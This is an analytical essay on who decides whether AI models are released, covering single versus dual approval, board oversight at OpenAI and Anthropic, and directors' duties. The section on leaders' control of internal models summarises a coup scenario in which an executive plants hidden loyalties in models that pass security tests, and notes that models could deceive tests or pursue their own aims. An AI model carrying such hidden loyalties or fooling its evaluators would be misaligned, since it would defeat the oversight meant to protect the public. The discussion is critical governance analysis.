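OpenAI lets its chief executive decide alone whether to release a model, while Anthropic requires two officers to agree. The usual case for a single decision-maker is that dangerous abilities are too uncertain for fixed rules, one named person is easier to hold responsible, advisers with a veto can stall, and companies need to move quickly to compete. All four premises have some truth, but they mostly show that somebody must use judgement and act in good time, which two or three people could also do.

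### The case for one decision-maker

Companies do not yet know how to write a rule that could settle a release by itself. Anthropic first specified its tests in advance, but dropped that approach in October 2024 because such tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It later stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models would need, calling such lists "overly rigid". OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, when it suspected two of its biology tests had become too easy to be informative. If tests go out of date this quickly, someone has to interpret their results.

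The need to interpret a safety framework is not in itself a reason to have one person do it. When the evidence is unclear, competent people will read it differently, and a company that relies on one person's reading may never hear the others. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ideally judge whether safety arguments are adequate. A company could also keep the judgement in-house but decide in advance how to handle doubtful cases, for example by treating a model as dangerous whenever its reviewers disagree.

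A single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible. If nine people vote for a release that goes wrong, each can claim that the other eight would have approved it anyway. When the chief executive decides alone, directors, courts and the public know whom to question, and the chief executive knows beforehand that they will.

Having one decision-maker improves accountability only if other people can find out what that person decided and act on it. OpenAI did not name the person who approved Astra's release, and its framework lets the chief executive delegate the decision. Coggins and colleagues count the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023 as a failed attempt to hold him to account. The threat of punishment is also weakest for the harms that safety frameworks cover, because losing a job or even a fortune is trivial compared with thousands of deaths. A company can also put names on the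 decision without leaving it to one person, by asking two people to sign.

OpenAI lets its leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) so that advisers cannot "filibuster". The worry is reasonable, because no test can prove that a model is safe, and an adviser who opposes a release can always ask for another test. Advisers also have a reason to delay, since people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom for a launch that came three months late.

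However, nobody has reported that advisers stalled any of the disputed releases since 2022. Critics of the GPT-4o launch complained instead that testers had only about a week. A deadline would guard against stalling, but the company would have to decide what happens if the advisers miss it. If the release goes ahead by default, managers can force it through by keeping the advisers short of staff, whereas if the model stays on hold, the advisers can block it by doing nothing. The company could avoid both problems by requiring the advisers to give a written finding at the deadline, based on whatever evidence they have.

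A company that takes two months longer than its rivals to decide on a release may lose customers, and if it is also the most careful company, the others gain more influence over how the industry behaves. Research on ordinary businesses gives this argument some support. Tuck School of Business' *The Case for Powerful CEOs* describes work by the finance professor Gordon Phillips, who found that companies with powerful chief executives are more likely to do well when their product markets are changing fast, as the AI market is. But Phillips studied what is good for the company, and a fast release that is good for the company may still be bad for everyone else.

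A second signature would probably also add little time, since two people can confer in an afternoon. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to concluding that the safeguards were sufficient, and during that time it was introducing controls and running tests. It would have needed to do that work however many people approved the result.

### The case against

The company earns the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who had no say in it. Suppose that Harrow, the invented company from earlier, expects to make $2 billion from Harrow-4, and that its customers would gain another $2 billion. The release also carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage of $5 billion exceeds the $4 billion of benefits, so society would be better off without the release. But Harrow is worth $100 billion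 and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, against a gain of $2 billion. Harrow's chief executive could approve the launch in good faith if he considered only the company's gains and losses.

Real chief executives have reasons for caution that these calculations leave out. A disaster could end their careers, lead to severe regulation and kill people they know. Executives have also made sacrifices for safety, as OpenAI's did in September 2026 when they stopped training the company's most capable models for 11 days.

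Adding decision-makers doesn't help if they also stand to gain from the release, which is a problem for critics of a single decision-maker. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are company leaders, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder of the company. The critics' argument therefore supports giving a say to people with no financial stake, such as the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, much more than it supports a bigger committee of executives.

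Any final decision-maker also depends on what other people tell him. An adviser who owes his position to the chief executive may tone down a finding or leave out a doubt, particularly if everyone knows the launch date. Even if nobody lies, each person who summarises the evidence for the next may make it sound a little more settled than it is.

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a well-known case of a warning not reaching the most senior decision-makers. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch. They feared that the freezing night they expected would stiffen the rubber seals in the booster joints and let hot gas through. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier launch, when gas had leaked badly past them.

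NASA's booster managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it among themselves. During the break, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection, although its engineers had not changed their minds. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

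The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. The commission believed they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

The Challenger disaster supports the worry that bad news won't reach the top, but it is poor evidence for adding approvals. NASA already required approval at several levels, and officials at each level relied on those below to report problems. An extra official at the top would have received the same incomplete account. A single decision-maker who had spoken directly to Thiokol's engineers might well have stopped the launch.

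The engineers also found that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. They couldn't, because they had little data from cold weather. On paper, OpenAI's framework puts the burden of proof in the right place, since the company needs sufficient safeguards before it can release a dangerous model. But a fixed launch date can shift that burden in practice. An adviser who has a week to test a model and knows the company has planned the launch party may feel he needs a very good reason to object.

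The remaining argument against a single decision-maker is that the worst mistakes are permanent. A company that wrongly withholds a safe model can release it next month, but a company that releases a dangerous one can't undo an attack or recover weights that somebody has copied. It therefore makes sense to accept wrongly withholding more safe models in order to release fewer dangerous ones.

This is the most persuasive of the three arguments, but delay can also do permanent harm. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers exploit them, and a model that speeds up medical research may save people who would otherwise die waiting. A company can also make a release easier to reverse, for example by starting with a few vetted customers and not releasing the weights. And a very cautious chief executive could avoid permanent mistakes without anyone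 else's approval. The argument shows that the standard for release should be strict. Whether a second approval is a good way to make it strict depends on how often reviewers make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes it makes. It assumes that every evaluator sometimes accepts bad projects and rejects good ones. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two evaluators both accept it, while in a "polyarchy" either one can accept it alone.

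Suppose each evaluator independently accepts a given project with probability *p*. The hierarchy accepts the project with probability *p*², and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones. The two systems differ only when the evaluators disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth doing on average.

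On this view, a chief executive who can overrule his advisers is a single evaluator, however many people he consults. Good advice may make him more accurate, but a release still needs only his approval. At Anthropic, a release that needs approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has to pass two evaluators.

Suppose that each reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Requiring approval from a second, independent reviewer reduces the share of unsafe models that get through from 10% to 1% (10% of 10%), but it also reduces the share of safe models that get through from 90% to 81%. The table applies these rates to 20,000 models, assuming that 5% are unsafe (19,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe).

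| | One approval | Two independent approvals | Two approvals, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models released | 17,100 | 15,390 | 16,245 |
| Safe models wrongly withheld | 1,900 | 3,610 | 2,755 |
| Unsafe models released | 100 | 10 | 55 |

The second independent approval stops 90 unsafe releases but also withholds another 1,710 safe models. That is 19 safe models for every unsafe one, so the second approval is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than 19 times as much harm as withholding a safe model.

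A second approval is worth having only if the average unsafe release costs more than 19 times as much as wrongly withholding a model. That average is lower than the cost of a catastrophe, because most unsafe releases would not end in one. Suppose that wrongly withholding a model costs $1 billion in lost benefits, and that a catastrophe costs $200 billion. If one unsafe release in ten leads to catastrophe, the average cost is $20 billion, and a second approval is just worth having. If only one in twenty does, the average is $10 billion, and a second approval is not worth having.

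Whether a second approval is worthwhile also depends on how common unsafe models are. If 20% of models were unsafe instead of 5%, it would be worthwhile when releasing an unsafe model was more than four times as bad as wrongly withholding a safe one. A company could reasonably require one approval for a routine update and two for a model close to a dangerous threshold.

Independence is the least realistic assumption here, because the two officers at Anthropic work together, read the same report and belong to the same company. Correlation measures how closely their verdicts move together, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always agree. At a correlation of 0.5, unsafe passes fall only to 5.5% (the earlier 1% plus half of 10% × 90%), so the second approval stops 45 unsafe releases instead of 90. It also withholds only 855 extra safe models, so the break-even ratio is still 19 and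 correlation doesn't make a second approval a bad idea in this case.

The result is worse if the reviewers share blind spots specifically about danger. For instance, both might rely on a test that a deceptive model can fool. If their verdicts had a correlation of 0.5 on unsafe models but were independent on safe ones, the company would withhold 1,710 extra safe models to stop 45 unsafe releases, or 38 for each one, double the earlier ratio. A second reviewer with different evidence, or different reasons to want the release, is therefore more useful than one who merely matches the first in seniority.

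People may also behave differently when they know someone else will check their work. In a 1985 draft of the article, Sah and Stiglitz let evaluators choose how strict to be, and found that those in a hierarchy are more lenient than those in a polyarchy. This leniency can be sensible. Suppose one strict reviewer would pass 10% of unsafe models, while two more relaxed reviewers would each pass 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If the two judge independently, together they pass about 90% of safe models and 4% of unsafe ones, which is better than the strict reviewer alone. But if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, they pass 12% of unsafe models, so requiring a second approval could make a company less safe even though its procedure looks more careful.

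The AI industry as a whole resembles a polyarchy, because any one of several companies can release a dangerous ability without the others' approval. If five companies each had a similar unsafe model, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance that at least one would release it would be 41%. Sah and Stiglitz's evaluators in a polyarchy are stricter because nobody rechecks their decisions and because another firm has already rejected some of the projects they see. A company about to be the first to release a dangerous ability has similar grounds for caution, since its rivals may have had good reasons to hold back. Once a rival has released a comparable model, a second release may add less harm, so the argument from marginal risk is stronger.

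Two reviewers would also take up less time than a full committee. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, observed that people use committees in the hope of avoiding the worst errors of individuals, but that committees take up a lot of their members' time. Their models also treat each decision as a yes or no, but reviewers of an AI model can ask for another safeguard or a smaller first release, so a disagreement between them need not end in a refusal.

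### Powerful chief executives and variable results

If several people's mistakes partly cancel out when they decide together, companies that leave decisions to one person should have more extreme results, both good and bad. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested this in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), using data on 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They used three signs of a powerful chief executive: having founded the company, being the only executive on its board, and holding the top titles alone, for example as both chairman and president.

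Adams and colleagues estimated each company's expected share returns from the movement of the whole market, then measured how far its actual returns strayed from that estimate in either direction. After they allowed for differences such as size, age, debt and industry, returns strayed 18.5% further when a founder was in charge and 4.6% further when the chief executive was the only executive on the board. The concentration of titles had no clear effect. In a separate test, they found about 22% more variation over time in the returns of companies run by founders.

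All three signs of power were associated with more variable share returns in industries that give managers more freedom, but none had a clear effect in industries that give them little.

The effect on average performance was mixed. Adams and colleagues found that founders' companies had higher returns on assets and higher market values relative to book value. Companies whose chief executive was the only executive on the board had higher market values but lower returns on assets. The study therefore provides no evidence that powerful chief executives are bad at their jobs. *Megalomaniac CEOs* (2011), a news report on a study in the *Journal of Management Studies*, likewise said that dominant chief executives drive companies to extremely good or extremely bad results, and that strong boards make the good results more likely.

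If a chief executive picks his company's safety advisers, they may also be excellent under one chief executive and weak under the next. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz concluded that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised. A very capable leader does a great deal of good by choosing capable people, and a poor one can presumably do as much damage.

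Altman and Amodei both helped found the companies they run, and few industries give managers as much freedom as AI does. This evidence suggests that their companies would have unusually variable results. Investors can offset losses at one company with gains at others by owning shares in many. People outside the company can't spread the risk of a catastrophe in this way, and even many excellent releases would not compensate its victims.

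This is an inference from share prices in the 1990s, and nobody has shown that founders' companies have more safety failures. Founders may also differ from other chief executives in ways unrelated to their power, although Adams and colleagues found in further tests that the pattern was consistent with power causing the variation. They also mention experiments in which groups made riskier choices, so sharing a decision doesn't always moderate it.

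Adams and colleagues found that returns were no more variable at companies where the chief executive helped choose the directors. They had anticipated that the chief executive's involvement might not matter much, because outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company regardless of who chooses them.

### Leaders' control of internal models

The approval model does not account for the harm a withheld AI model can do. A company can refuse to release a model and still use it internally, which gives the people who run the company abilities that nobody outside has. A chief executive who holds a model back may be protecting the public and adding to his own power at the same time.

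Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the head of an AI company could eventually use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They list leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt this, along with heads of state and military officials. They reason that even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can delay carrying out orders, and employees can go to the press. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work.

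In one scenario, a chief executive first replaces his research staff with AI systems that obey only him, so that no employee is left to object. Those systems then build the next generation of models with a hidden loyalty to him, which each generation passes on to the next. The models behave normally in security tests, and the military eventually adopts them and comes to depend on systems that will follow his orders.

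A quicker way would be to keep the best models for himself. He could use them to plan a political strategy, design weapons, or hack into military robots that others had built. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the largest AI company in 2030 will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's capacity range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion of them at once.

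The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and weapons design, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge is far beyond the systems of 2025. The risks from hidden loyalties and AI soldiers also depend on governments handing important work to these systems. Researchers have built models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it, so hidden loyalty is possible in principle. But this falls far short of showing that a loyalty could survive several generations of training and the scrutiny of a suspicious army.

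Competition is another obstacle to a coup. If several companies have similar models, the plotter's rivals could help a government detect and resist the plot. Davidson and colleagues think the danger would be much greater with a single leading company, but still serious with several. The models might also refuse to take part, but the chief executive may control how his company trains them to refuse. If the models instead pursued aims of their own, the coup might succeed at first and then leave them in charge.

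It is also unclear whether any chief executive would want to do this. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many would. They think the most plausible culprit is someone who at first seeks only a moderate amount of power, and who might sincerely believe that holding back would lead to catastrophe. This is uncomfortably close to how companies already reason about careless rivals, although overthrowing a government is far more extreme than racing a competitor.

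Measures against a coup can also create dangers. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share their strongest models with several independent parties, so that no small group has them to itself. But sharing a model with more parties gives people more opportunities to steal or misuse it. A politician who feared one chief executive might also cite that fear as a reason to replace him with an ally. Davidson and colleagues admit that a leader bent on seizing power could remove many of the safeguards along the way, and they put more trust in measures he can't remove alone, such as government oversight.

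The full scenario is speculative, and no one knows how likely it is. But when one person controls both the release of a model and its use inside the company, a decision against release does not limit what that person can do with it. This weaker claim is enough to matter for safety frameworks.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that once a developer's models reach the threshold for automated AI research, the developer should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to cover internal tools, which often have fewer restrictions than the public product, and the possibility that somebody secretly modifies a model. Anthropic therefore wants rules for internal use to bind even the chief executive, backed by monitoring or by limits on what each person can access.

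Anthropic's plan for itself is less demanding. It intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and for training that departs from its constitution, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The company plans to publish noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports, subject to outside review. Such logs would make it much harder to insert a hidden loyalty into a model, as long as the chief executive can't switch them off or decide who sees the results. The policy doesn't specify who would investigate suspicious behaviour by the chief executive.

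In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, so by its own account the industry now needs these controls. It still makes no unconditional commitment to the stricter version, giving the general reason that no single developer can make the whole industry safe. That reasoning is more convincing for a pause in development, which may leave a company behind its rivals, than for limits on insiders. A company loses very little by stopping its chief executive from secretly retraining a model. The wider controls would slow researchers somewhat by restricting their access, but Anthropic could bind its own chief executive without waiting for anyone else.

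## Whether a board can check the chief executive

To reverse a release decision, a board needs timely information, directors willing to disagree with the chief executive, the legal power to stop him, and the ability to withstand opposition. Suppose the directors of Harrow, the invented company, want to stop the launch of Harrow-4. They need to see the safety panel's finding before launch day, with enough help to understand it. Most of them must not owe their seats to the chief executive, and the company's rules must let them overrule him. They also have to be able to keep to their decision if he resists or his staff threaten to leave with him.

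OpenAI's board had the legal power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but it could not hold out.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the time, a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. Investors could not vote on the nonprofit board's membership, and Altman had no shares he could use to replace the directors, so nobody could legally overturn their decision.

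The only reason the directors gave in public was that Altman had made their job harder by not being consistently candid with them. They gave no examples and did not mention the safety of any model.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the announcement. Other investors pressed the board to take him back. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting for the dismissal. Many employees admired Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

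Altman returned five days after his dismissal, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The new board then had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

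### What the dismissal proves

One reading is that a board cannot remove a popular chief executive, whatever its legal powers. An AI company's value depends heavily on a few hundred skilled people, who can leave within days if a rival or an investor will hire them all. OpenAI's directors could legally have refused to resign, but they might then have governed a company with almost no staff while its former employees built the same models at Microsoft under less oversight.

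Another reading is that the directors handled a defensible decision badly. They warned almost nobody, had no lasting successor ready, and didn't explain themselves to employees who were deciding whom to believe. WilmerHale's findings partly support this view. But a board that consults widely before dismissing a chief executive gives him time to organise against it. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, so at least for him the decision was not a sudden impulse.

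OpenAI's summary also allows a third reading, that the episode had little to do with safety. Whether that reading holds depends on how narrowly one defines a safety concern. Directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't oversee his safety decisions, and the old board had already received disputed accounts of GPT-4's review. Former directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that they had raised concerns about safety processes, and Toner called the company's mission "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

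The trial produced some support for the board's stated reason. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. Under cross-examination, Altman said he believed he was trustworthy but conceded that at times in his life he had not told the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost anyone would have to concede that under oath, so Murati's testimony carries more weight, though she and Altman had been on opposite sides of a bitter dispute.

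The second reading explains why the board lost so quickly, but better preparation might not have saved the board. A careful inquiry would have weakened the employees' threat only if it had persuaded many of them.

Stopping a release is also much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive. Few employees would resign over a two-month delay, and a chief executive who complied would lose little. A board may therefore be able to delay a model despite the events of 2023, but those events suggest that it would struggle to discipline a chief executive who ignored the delay. A chief executive who knows this can argue harder against it.

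### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) six months after Altman's return. When Altman left the committee in September 2024, its four members were Zico Kolter (the chair), D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, according to Peters. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Until 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots.

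Christiano would be an unusual choice if OpenAI wanted a quiet committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. This is stronger than Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the SSC can review decisions but only the full board can reverse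 them.

It is less clear whether OpenAI needs the SSC's permission before every major release. The memorandum promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which suggests that permission is required. But the right has to be consistent with practice before the restructuring, when, according to OpenAI (2025), the SSC oversaw major releases and could delay one until its concerns were resolved. If the SSC hasn't finished its work by launch day, the model would automatically have to wait only if approval were required. The contract between the company and the nonprofit should settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

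The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. That fits the memorandum better than the framework, which gives the final decision to the chief executive. The two documents are compatible if the committee can stop a release that Altman has approved.

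### Whom the committee answers to

The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, not the company, and answers to the nonprofit's board, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company's charter must also require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.

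This rule is strict but has two weaknesses. The memorandum applies it to the company's board and the members of the SSC but not to executives, and Altman approves releases as chief executive. The mission is also so broad that a director who wants an early release can argue, perhaps sincerely, that the model will help humanity.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards in July. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their appointments to a possible stock market listing. Both men run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. A director whose company relies on OpenAI's products has a reason to want them released on time, though that doesn't mean either man would approve a dangerous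 model.

The attorneys general anticipated this problem by requiring OpenAI's nonprofit to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who did not serve on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano would meet this condition if he serves only on the nonprofit's board, the only one he said he was joining.

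Kolter can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. But if Altman doesn't tell the directors about a problem, Kolter won't learn of it through this arrangement either. He and his colleagues are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. It is unknown whether the committee had heard about the earlier security failures that led to the Hugging Face attack.

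Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be weak evidence about oversight. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the 2025 terms. A few part-time directors would struggle to play that role without staff.

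### Whether the committee has used its power

The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that in November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. Six months later, when he had to answer under oath, he testified that besides making the two formal requests for delay, the committee had often held up a model by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

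This is the best evidence that a board can check release decisions at OpenAI. It also partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But Kolter didn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

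Later delays add little evidence about whether a board can check the chief executive. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns from the company's researchers and does not mention the committee.

If OpenAI broke the 2025 terms, the California attorney general could take it to court in San Francisco. The state is also entitled to regular meetings with the company and to advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. OpenAI does not need the state's consent for those changes, so it could weaken the committee after telling the attorney general, who would then have to find legal grounds to object.

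### How Anthropic's trust elects the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot stop a release in most cases, but it chooses most of the directors through its Class T shares, which carry no right to profits. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and this was to rise to three as time passed and the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

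By October 2026 the board had seven seats. The trust could fill four of them but had filled only three, with Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The other directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The vacancy mattered because the chief executive breaks ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the three directors chosen by the trust had voted to stop a release and the other three to allow it, Dario Amodei would have decided.

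The trust could fix this problem by filling the seat. Even then, it could not dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade the directors it had chosen, or replace them with people who agreed with it. That is a credible threat over months, but a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors, so Amodei does not control who they are. This makes them more independent than most boards, but they may lack the expertise to challenge a technical judgement. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

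### How the trust's power can change

Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs the trust, so it is hard to establish how secure the trust is. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, which examines an earlier version of the company's charter, concludes that Anthropic cannot take away the trust's powers while Class T shares exist. Converting those shares into ordinary ones requires the trust's consent. But AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust.

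Both could be right, because the charter protects the trust from the company, but the unpublished agreement may let a large enough majority of shareholders rewrite the trust. In a post, loops reaches much the same conclusion.

Anthropic's planned share offering will change who those shareholders are. The seven co-founders, including both Amodeis, will have a narrow majority of the votes on general matters, which lets them choose the directors the trust does not. Anthropic will also issue a class of shares that gives its other employees votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and the employees together to overrule the trust.

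The trust's independence would then depend on the staff. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no formal vote and still forced the board out. Anthropic's employees will have a vote and could use it to protect the trust against the founders. But they will also own shares whose value could fall if the trust held back a major model.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, Anthropic plans to have its directors serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. This would make it harder for new investors to replace the board quickly. The trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq requirements, including the requirement that its nominating and corporate governance committee be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

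### Founders who control the votes

Meta's board is in a weaker position than either of these. Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, which has given him about three-fifths of all votes. The directors can legally dismiss him as chief executive or order him to hold back a model. But under Delaware law, whoever holds most of the votes can normally remove directors without giving a reason, so he could replace the board and reverse its decision.

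Elon Musk is similarly secure. He merged his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). Regulatory filings from before the merger showed that he held nearly 80% of SpaceX's votes, though the merger has probably changed the exact figure.

Directors at such companies can still ask awkward questions, refuse to approve a document they consider false, or resign and explain why. A public resignation over an unsafe model would alarm customers and regulators, but a founder who is willing to accept that can still release the model.

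According to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The important difference is that the votes of Anthropic's founders do not elect the majority of the board, so a founder who wanted to remove hostile directors would first have to deal with the trust.

### Directors' duties under Delaware law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are Delaware companies, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors have and to whom they owe them. (SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.) Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves.

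Courts seldom question the merits of a board's decisions. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder has to overcome that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in how they decided. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness alone.

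The rule protects cautious decisions as much as reckless ones. If Harrow's board withheld Harrow-4 after reading the safety panel's finding, shareholders who sued over a billion dollars in lost sales would almost certainly lose. Directors who say the law forces them to release a profitable model are therefore mistaken. The board would have much the same protection if it read the same finding and approved the launch.

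Directors have less protection when they fail to pay attention. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals, the court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them about legal compliance. Later decisions made directors liable if they had no such system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Both failures count as disloyalty, so a company can't waive damages for them. Shareholders rarely won such cases in the two decades after *Caremark*.

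*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made these claims more likely to succeed. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream.

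A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court refused to dismiss the claim, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

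Model safety is at least as central to an AI company as food safety was to Blue Bell, the ice cream maker. A board that never discussed its models' dangerous abilities would be exposed to liability. But OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, which probably satisfies the requirement to have an oversight system. A shareholder would then have to prove that the directors knew of a serious warning and deliberately did nothing. If the directors had discussed the warning and decided that the safeguards were good enough, the business judgment rule would protect them again.

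Courts have also been more willing to punish directors for ignoring the law than for taking business risks. Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety rules, but AI developers have few rules on when a model is safe enough to release. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which helps shareholders who sue directors because a knowing breach of the framework can also be a breach of the law.

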